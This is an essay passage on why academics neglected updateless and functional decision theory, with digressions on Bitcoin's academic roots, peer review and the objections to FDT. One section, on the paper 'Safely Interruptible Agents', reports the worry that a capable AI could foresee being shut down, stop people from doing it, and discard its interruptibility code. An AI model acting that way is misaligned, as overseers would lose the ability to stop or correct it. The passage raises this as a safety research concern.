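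Both subjects he considered neglected entered the literature through universities during the period he thought hostile to them. Nozick was a professor at Harvard when he published Newcomb's problem, and Hugh Everett proposed the many-worlds interpretation in his 1957 doctoral thesis at Princeton. Tetlock was also a professor. These cases suggest that the academic methods of the time delayed the acceptance of strange ideas more than they prevented people from having them.

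### The choice of problems

Armstrong, who worked at a university, thought that academics were often productive and that the challenge was to get them working on the right problems. He blamed specialisation and a lack of urgency, saying that academics had no strong feeling that some questions mattered far more than the ones they were already working on. Wei Dai then asked what had led academics to choose the right problems when they did. Nobody in the published conversation offered a worked-out answer.

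In the comments on LessWrong, Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher then writing as Vanessa Kowalski, objected to lumping all disciplines together. She thought mathematics and physics had a very impressive record and saw no reason to think they had declined in recent decades. She didn't think the same of academic philosophy, although individual philosophers had produced important ideas. Even in the best case, she said, scientists choose problems because they find them interesting, not for their consequences in the world. She thought that one person or a small group usually makes a major conceptual breakthrough by taking a bold risk, and that other academics join in once there are concrete results to build on.

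On this account, economists dealt so quickly with the absent-minded driver because it reached them as a precise puzzle. Nobody had given academics a similarly precise statement of the problem that UDT solved. Wei Dai wanted a single theory that covered copies, predictions and anthropic reasoning, which academics studied in different fields.

Kosoy's account could hold even if academic incentives weren't corrupt. A field that rewards honest work on well-defined problems would still leave gaps between those problems, and someone would have to take a risk to fill them. But the account doesn't explain why the people who took that risk with UDT were outside universities, where they had less time for research and no colleagues nearby. Explaining that requires some form of Yudkowsky's argument that a failed risk does more harm to a career inside academia than outside it.

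### Outsiders or newcomers

In the Facebook conversation, Slepnev withdrew the idea that some steps need outsiders and suggested calling them "newcomer steps". Wei Dai answered that PhD students give every academic field a constant supply of newcomers, yet only people who stayed out of academia altogether had taken the missing steps. He asked whether Slepnev was sure that being new to the field was what mattered.

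PhD students, however, are newcomers who learn the field's problems from people who work on them, and who need those people's approval to get a degree and then a job. Someone who arrives from another field with a secure position does not need that approval. In quantum computing, for example, Aaronson noted that people outside theoretical computer science had to take the decisive steps. The best-known early proposals were by Richard Feynman at Caltech and David Deutsch at Oxford, physicists who were outsiders to computer science but not to academia.

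Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested something similar on a large scale. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active and compared their fields with similar ones whose leading scientists had lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the field, while other researchers published about 8% more. The new papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to be highly cited. Many were written by researchers who had not previously been active in the field.

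The results favour Slepnev's word over his original one. Newcomers made valuable contributions that they had apparently been reluctant to make while the leading figure was alive, but they were professional scientists, mostly with academic careers. The study doesn't show what amateurs would have done, and decision theory had no single dominant figure whose death could have opened the field to newcomers. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that people have to leave academia to take steps that a field's established members won't. Staying outside academia doesn't guarantee independence either, since Wei Dai, by his own account, at first deferred to the academic consensus about copies.

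### Where Bitcoin came from

Wei Dai's second main example was Bitcoin. In 1998 he had proposed a forerunner called b-money. On LessWrong he argued that academics working on digital money had gone in the wrong direction, so anyone who wanted to invent Bitcoin had to start again from basic cryptography. He couldn't think of anything Bitcoin used from the hundreds of academic papers on digital money. By contrast, the few people who worked on the problem outside academia had quickly converged on ideas like Bitcoin.

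A digital coin is only data, so its owner could copy it and spend it twice. In the 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum designed digital cash that relied on a bank to prevent this. Bitcoin's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, replaced the bank with a public record of all payments, which computers across the internet maintain together. These computers compete to solve a puzzle using a hash function, which turns any input into an apparently random string of binary digits. They try one input after another until one of them gets an output that starts with enough zeros. If the puzzle requires ten zeros, about one attempt in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 succeeds. The winner adds the next batch of payments to the record and receives some new bitcoins.

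In *Bitcoin's Academic Pedigree* (2017), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Jeremy Clark traced nearly all of Bitcoin's technical components to academic literature, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s.

| Part of Bitcoin | Earlier academic work | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A record that nobody can secretly alter | Linked timestamps, 1991–1997 | Proving when a document existed |
| A quick way to check entries in the record | Merkle trees, 1980 | Checking a directory of digital certificates |
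| Puzzles that are costly to solve | Proof of work, 1992 | Deterring spam |
| Agreement among computers, some of them dishonest | Byzantine fault tolerance, 1982 onwards | Keeping separate computers consistent |
| Influence in proportion to computing power | Work on fake identities, 2005 | Stopping an attacker from posing as many users |
| Public keys in place of names | Digital pseudonyms, 1981 | Anonymous e-mail |

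Nakamoto did not borrow all of this directly. His paper cited the work on timestamps, but it did not cite the literature on fault tolerance or use its vocabulary. The line between insiders and outsiders is also blurred. Adam Back, who independently invented a simpler form of proof of work in 1997, was both a postdoctoral researcher and a member of the Cypherpunks community. Some of the "academic" work came from companies. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who devised the linked timestamps, worked at Bellcore, a telephone research company.

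Wei Dai's claim is fairly accurate if read literally. Of the six items in the table, only the use of public keys as identities had much to do with the academic work on digital money, because Chaum went on to apply it to electronic commerce. The other researchers were thinking about documents, spam or unreliable computers. But the claim doesn't show that academics had little to offer, because people in neighbouring fields were publishing most of the parts of the answer that the specialists in digital cash had missed.

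Narayanan and Clark thought Nakamoto's achievement lay in how Bitcoin's parts support one another. A secure record gives the currency its value, the valuable currency rewards people for supplying computing power, and the computing power keeps the record secure. By 2005 academics had worked out how to base agreement on computing power, but not what would motivate anyone to supply it. B-money and a similar scheme, bit gold, had a currency that could have provided that motive, but no clear way to settle disagreements about the record.

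With UDT, as with Bitcoin, the missing step was to combine ideas from different fields, which fits Armstrong's complaint about specialisation. Incentives probably also contributed, since Narayanan and Clark observed that universities don't adequately reward academics for releasing code or working with practitioners. A university researcher who had thought of Bitcoin would have had to do a lot of both to get it running.

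### The missing failures

The whole argument rests on two examples, which the participants chose because they had succeeded. Scott Alexander made a related objection in his Slate Star Codex review of *Inadequate Equilibria*. He compared part of the book to advising everyone to buy shares because Warren Buffett got rich that way, which ignores the people who bought shares and lost money. Alexander thought Yudkowsky gave too little weight to the mistakes people avoid by deferring to expert opinion.

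The same problem affects the comparison between amateurs and academics. If 10,000 amateurs each have a 1 in 5,000 chance of making a major advance, two will succeed on average, and anyone who hears only about those two might conclude that amateurs are remarkably good at research. Nobody in the debate tried to count the failed amateur theories of rational choice or the failed proposals for digital money.

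Wei Dai's preferred measure, results per unit of work, is the right one in principle. But he compared the small groups that had produced the ideas he admired, which were the groups that had done best, with academics as a whole, including all those whose papers led nowhere. A fair test would require choosing a set of open problems in advance and recording all the work on them, by amateurs and academics alike. Even for Bitcoin, an observer in 2017 could not have been sure whether to credit amateurs or academics, because nobody had established who Nakamoto was or whether he had a university job.

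## Why universities were slow to take it up: peer review, framing and rigour

The outsiders on Facebook disagreed about whether they or the academics were to blame for universities neglecting updateless decision theory. One of the outsiders had recently put a different idea through peer review, and they also disagreed about whether that had been worth doing.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong studied how interruptions affect machines that learn from rewards. Suppose a robot earns more for fetching boxes from outdoors than for sorting them indoors, but people have to switch it off and carry it in when it rains. It may learn to stay indoors, because the interruptions make fetching look less rewarding. They proved that one standard learning algorithm avoids this bias, so that in the long run it acts as if nobody would interrupt it again.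 A second algorithm does so after a small change, as does an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

Yudkowsky thought the paper far weaker than Armstrong's other work on the subject. He said that getting it into a mainstream venue had forced Armstrong to remove the caveats and any admission that the work was incomplete. The published paper still contains some caveats. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already chosen the right rewards, doubt that every algorithm will be easy to adapt, and say that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

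But they leave out the limitation that Yudkowsky cared about most. In *Interruptibility*, a wiki entry that also calls the paper "groundbreaking", Yudkowsky (2017) explained that the method only changes what an agent learns from an interruption that has already happened. A more capable AI might foresee that people would switch it off, and stop them because it could not otherwise achieve its aims. It would also have no reason to keep the code that made it interruptible. The paper offers its result about the idealised agent as a "counter-example" to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown, so a reader new to the subject could easily have thought the problem was closer to a solution than it was.

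Armstrong conceded that the mathematics was "fun but ultimately pointless" and that the paper said little about AI safety. But he found writing it immensely useful because it taught him to put problems in terms that machine-learning researchers like. He also hoped that once they accepted a simple version of the problem, he could present harder versions as the same problem with an extra assumption. This worked to some extent. Later in 2017 a DeepMind team made interruptibility one of eight problems in a set of simple safety tests, although Orseau was on the team.

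Bensinger accepted Armstrong's reasons but worried that if the best-known papers on alignment all played down their real purpose, many researchers might learn the wrong lessons from them before anyone stated the actual concern. He said that MIRI had the same difficulty, and that very few of its academic publications came close to explaining why it cared about a result. MIRI had tried publishing a short paper without the full rationale and putting a longer version online that included it. It had also tried explaining a result's significance more candidly in the blog post announcing it.

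### Framing and specialisation

Slepnev asked Yudkowsky why Nick Bostrom was not excited about TDT or UDT. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, and was an expert on anthropic reasoning, the subject that had led Wei Dai to UDT. He was also friendly to the outsiders, so his lack of interest was harder to explain than a stranger's would have been.

Wei Dai pointed out that Bostrom had mentioned both theories in *Superintelligence* (2014) as newer candidates still under development. Slepnev had expected more than one superficial mention from a specialist. Wei Dai then recalled that Bostrom's questions at a workshop had suggested he didn't understand UDT very well, and guessed that Bostrom was too busy. Armstrong had presented the idea to Bostrom a few times without fully getting it across, and thought it was hard to ignore probabilities after a lifetime of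 working with them. Yudkowsky suggested that Bostrom might share his own doubt that decision theory could eliminate anthropic probability.

Bostrom does not appear in the published threads, so the others were guessing. But a colleague had explained the idea to him in person, so the lack of a journal article can hardly have been the main obstacle. Yudkowsky's suggestion is also compatible with Bostrom having understood the theory well enough and disagreed with it.

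Wei Dai was troubled that many LessWrong readers had understood UDT without much difficulty and recognised it as a step forward. He thought that if joining academia made people worse at this, nobody should encourage them to join. Slepnev replied that most of those readers had first met the subject in Yudkowsky's post on Newcomb's problem, which emphasised decisions over probabilities. He called that post the best example of persuasion he had ever seen. In his view, academics had the necessary skill but had not yet accepted the framing, and once they did they would be "uniquely good at digging into this idea". Refusing to make the effort to persuade them therefore seemed clearly wrong to him.

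This is a good answer to Wei Dai's comparison. The comparison also suffers from self-selection, because people who found LessWrong's approach to decision theory unconvincing had little reason to stay and discuss it. But Slepnev had not followed his own advice, as Wei Dai pointed out on LessWrong. Slepnev replied that he had thought peer review nice but unnecessary while he was working on MIRI's mathematics, and had changed his mind only after he had mostly left.

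Armstrong applied his complaint about specialisation to his own work. He was sure he could have published his older arguments for one side of the debate about anthropic probability. But the people in that debate were not ready for a paper in which he argued that the probability they were debating did not exist. People who studied how probability and decision fit together weren't interested in anthropics, and he had not been willing to rewrite it in their terms. He guessed that both groups found the paper interesting but didn't think it addressed their own questions.

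In the comments on LessWrong, Kosoy said she thought UDT was not "sufficiently appetizing" because it lacked a solid mathematical foundation. To attract computer scientists, she said, the alignment community would have to produce enough impressive mathematics to interest people who didn't care about its applications. If she was right, better explanations would not be enough.

### The paper that MIRI could not get written

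Attempts to publish TDT fit Slepnev's view that the outsiders had communicated badly. Yudkowsky wrote a very long account of the theory, which MIRI lists as a 2010 working paper. A LessWrong user who tried to read an early copy complained that the text broke off, with a note to that effect, before giving the promised formal presentation of the algorithm.

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, next tried to hire a philosopher. *Funding Good Research*, a 2012 LessWrong post, announced a $20,000 grant to Rachael Briggs for an introductory paper on TDT. Briggs had a doctorate from MIT and, according to Briggs's CV, held research fellowships at two Australian universities and later became a professor at Stanford. Maxim Kesin recommended a similar approach on Facebook five years later, saying that joining academia demanded a lot and that it would be better to win over people who already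 had standing there.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, expected that even someone as skilled as Briggs would need many months to write the paper. Deciding which points to emphasise was hard, as was fitting 200 pages' worth of material into the 20 or 30 that a journal would print. One commenter thought that a single paper by Briggs would attract more attention than dozens by other people. Another warned that nobody could guarantee acceptance by the journals the institute wanted.

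The paper does not appear in MIRI's list of publications. In 2017 a LessWrong user recalled that MIRI had tried to hire an academic to get TDT through peer review and that it "didn't work out", without giving a reason. Alex Altair, a MIRI research fellow, wrote a shorter and more precise account in 2013. MIRI published Altair's paper directly on its website so that readers would not have to wait two years for a journal, and said it might submit the paper later. MIRI's publications page still lists Altair's paper as a working paper.

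By August 2017, MIRI had gone seven years without getting an introduction to TDT into a philosophy journal. This weakens Wei Dai's suspicion that academics could not recognise the missing step, because few of them had seen it in a form they would normally read. Wei Dai answered that academics can recognise a result without peer review. Bitcoin supports his point, since computer scientists were soon studying it even though Nakamoto never published in a journal. But Bitcoin was a working system with real money in it, which gave academics a reason to notice it that a decision theory doesn't offer.

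### A referee's report

MIRI tried again in 2017 under a new name, "functional decision theory" (FDT). People were using "UDT" for several different ideas, and MIRI's *New paper* (2017) presented FDT as a broader term with fewer philosophical commitments. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) defined FDT and defended it as a theory of rational choice.

One of their examples was Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who is very good at predicting people finds you dying in the desert, and will take you to town only if he expects you to pay him once you get there. CDT and EDT agents would see no reason to pay after reaching town, so he leaves them behind. He rescues an FDT agent because he predicts that it will pay.

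Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) wrote that he had advised the editors to accept a resubmission with major revisions, but they rejected the paper because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems. He published his report to explain why the theory had trouble gaining traction in academic philosophy and, separately, why he thought it was wrong. He said his disagreement was no reason to reject the paper, since he was rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers.

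Schwarz thought a publishable paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. He thought this paper met only the first standard. It switched between two different questions: what would happen if the agent took one box, and what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. It did not mention similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. It also treated CDT and EDT as if everyone agreed both were faulty, although each had defenders who denied that it ever went wrong. He thought a few more rounds of revision could have fixed the paper, and said its authors' outsider status was not the reason the editors had rejected it.

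These are ordinary complaints, and most would have applied equally to a professor's paper. They are consistent with Yudkowsky's general argument about incentives, since revising a paper several times for journals that accept under 5% of submissions takes patience, and a researcher outside academia gains little from it. But they don't suggest that the referee was unable to see what was new, and he understood the theory well enough to propose a clearer way of stating it.

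### The objections to the theory

Schwarz's simplest objection is a blackmail case. Someone knows a secret that would ruin you and will keep quiet if you pay $1. You know you will never face this situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because a person who refuses is unlikely to be blackmailed in the first place. Schwarz thought this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be.

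FDT's advice depends on how well the blackmailer predicts people. Suppose he demands $1, exposure would cost you $1,000,000, and he threatens only those he expects to pay but is wrong once in ten million cases. People who always refuse lose $1,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $0.10 on average, while people who always pay lose about $1, so FDT recommends refusing. If he were wrong once in a hundred cases, refusing would cost $10,000 on average, and FDT would recommend paying. An FDT agent who loses $1,000,000 by refusing to pay $1 has therefore been extremely unlucky.

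One reader made roughly this defence in the comments on Schwarz's post. Schwarz agreed that, averaged over a population, selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents. But he preferred to ask which theory gives better results in each decision problem, regardless of how the agent came to face it, and he admitted that he could not prove this was the right test.

A LessWrong user called dxu replied differently, arguing that the blackmailer has to consider what you would do, so you may be only the hypothetical version of yourself in his prediction, and refusing makes that more likely. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. The argument that you may be hypothetical is more convincing if the predictor runs a detailed simulation that might have experiences of its own than if the blackmailer is simply a good judge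 of character, which gives you no such reason to doubt that you are real.

His second case is harder to answer with averages. You are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. An FDT agent therefore has the child, while a CDT agent in the same position declines and has a much better life.

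The reader who defended FDT over blackmail replied that your grandfather must have reasoned the same way, and so must every ancestor before him. The reader argued that this makes the story inconsistent if everyone's choice is certain to match. If the match is only likely, FDT at least lowers the chance that you are never born. Schwarz had meant the uncertain version, and could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents did better in it. They do better only if people who were never born are counted as having done worse.

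The third objection is the most damaging to the theory as mathematics. FDT, like UDT, has difficulty working out what would follow from a logical falsehood. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods in proofs by contradiction and accept whatever follows, but in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT worked that way, the agent could conclude that taking both boxes would leave the opaque one empty, and also that it would leave $1,000,000 inside.

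The agent could try to block such conclusions, but then its probabilities would break the usual rules, because it would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. Schwarz asked why the agent couldn't instead suppose that it was the kind of agent that chooses a certain option, which would at least be possible. Yudkowsky and Soares had named the problem as the main open question for their theory, and nobody has produced an accepted solution.

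Schwarz also doubted that people need FDT to get its benefits. A CDT agent that cares about its twin will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and one with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. If he had to build an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would choose a CDT agent that cared about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thought such situations practically never arise.

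### What a journal accepted

In May 2020 *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals, published the other paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). Levinstein and Soares presented new counterexamples to both CDT and EDT and offered FDT as a theory that handled them all. In the accepted version, they acknowledge that a full specification of FDT will need a "non-trivial theory of logical counterfactuals", an account of what would follow if a mathematical fact were different.

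The journal therefore accepted a paper with the same gap in its theory that Schwarz had found in the other one. Levinstein, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, was an academic philosopher, and the paper cited the related work by Meacham and Spohn. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Yudkowsky and Soares's article, described the earlier paper as a fairly high-level comparison of FDT with its two rivals, and at that level of detail the gap was probably easier to accept. One acceptance and one rejection, by different referees, cannot establish why the outcomes differed, but the acceptance shows that philosophers were willing to publish the idea without first agreeing with it or seeing it completed.

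Publication did not win many of them over. In October 2018 the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves said on a podcast (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*) that nobody had written up functional, timeless or updateless decision theory as precisely as CDT and EDT. She could not tell whether they were a genuine competitor or "just some intriguing ideas" that might one day lead to one.

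William MacAskill, also a philosopher at Oxford, observed in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that many people in LessWrong's circle took FDT very seriously while academic decision theorists did not. In his best-known counterexample, you choose between two boxes. One is empty and costs $100. The other is free, but you can see that it contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor, wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because it expected you to pay the $100. Under FDT, you should take the box with the bomb unless you value your life at more than about $10²⁶ ($100 × 10²⁴), since agents who would take it almost never find a bomb there. Many people regard this as a decisive objection. Defenders reply, as they do about blackmail, that such a situation almost never arises.

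Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought the two sides were partly asking different questions. In *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, he said he hoped nobody would want to build an AI that used CDT, and that causal decision theorists wouldn't recommend it either, because of the bad consequences. The two sides differ over which questions are interesting and what words such as "right" mean. This supports Slepnev's view that framing mattered, but it makes his remedy look less promising, because people who agree about machines may still disagree about what a person should do.

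Wei Dai later came closer to the critics' view. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he wrote that MIRI had perhaps been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance. He suggested that philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this line of thinking revealed new problems, and he listed seven. One was that people seem to care specially about themselves, whereas UDT assigns value to whole histories of the world and does not accommodate such a preference. If two copies of you each want money for themselves, their aims conflict even though they are identical.

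In March 2024 he said that neither he nor anyone else had found a rigorous formulation of UDT without serious open problems, and that he now considered it more a promising direction than a good decision theory. He was not sure that a person should pay in the counterfactual mugging, though he was more confident that people should build AIs that would. Greaves's doubt about precision had therefore been reasonable, and better presentation alone could not have removed it.

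### Work since 2024

The paper by Yudkowsky and Soares does not seem to have appeared in a journal. They last revised the online version in May 2018, and MIRI still listed it only as a preprint in July 2026. Academic interest in the theory has continued on a small scale. *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), in the proceedings of the Amsterdam Colloquium, discusses FDT together with the problem of supposing the impossible.

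Some of the newer work comes from AI research. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that are part of the world they are trying to predict, and so must also predict their own behaviour. Such an agent is uncertain about its own policy, and its beliefs about that policy are connected to its beliefs about other agents that work in similar ways. When it considers an action, it therefore also gets evidence about what they will do. The method is a form of EDT that captures some of FDT's main intuitions without using logical counterfactuals, which nobody could define and which the paper calls the theory's "most problematic element".

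*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) calls FDT an interesting alternative but defends CDT in realistic versions of the problems. In a realistic Newcomb's problem, the predictor might sort people into categories and forecast from those, without reproducing anyone's reasoning. FDT's usual case for taking one box assumes a predictor that does reproduce the agent's reasoning. The paper argues that without this assumption, FDT may lose its claim to succeed where CDT and EDT fail.

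Philosophers who know the theory well still argue against it online. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a blog post, reports that almost all analytic philosophers sympathetic to the LessWrong community complain about its mistakes in philosophy, especially in decision theory. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied, without giving figures, that many of the most accomplished philosophers now do some of their work in AI companies and independent research organisations, and that a significant share of them accept some form of FDT. If the claim is right, the theory has professional supporters whom a search of philosophy journals would miss.

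The outsiders have meanwhile done less to persuade universities. The newest theoretical papers on MIRI's list date from 2021, and the papers listed for 2024 and 2025 concern AI evaluations, computing requirements and international agreements to halt dangerous development. Readers commenting on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* discussed MIRI's decision to put policy and communications ahead of research. Wei Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory by then and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress.
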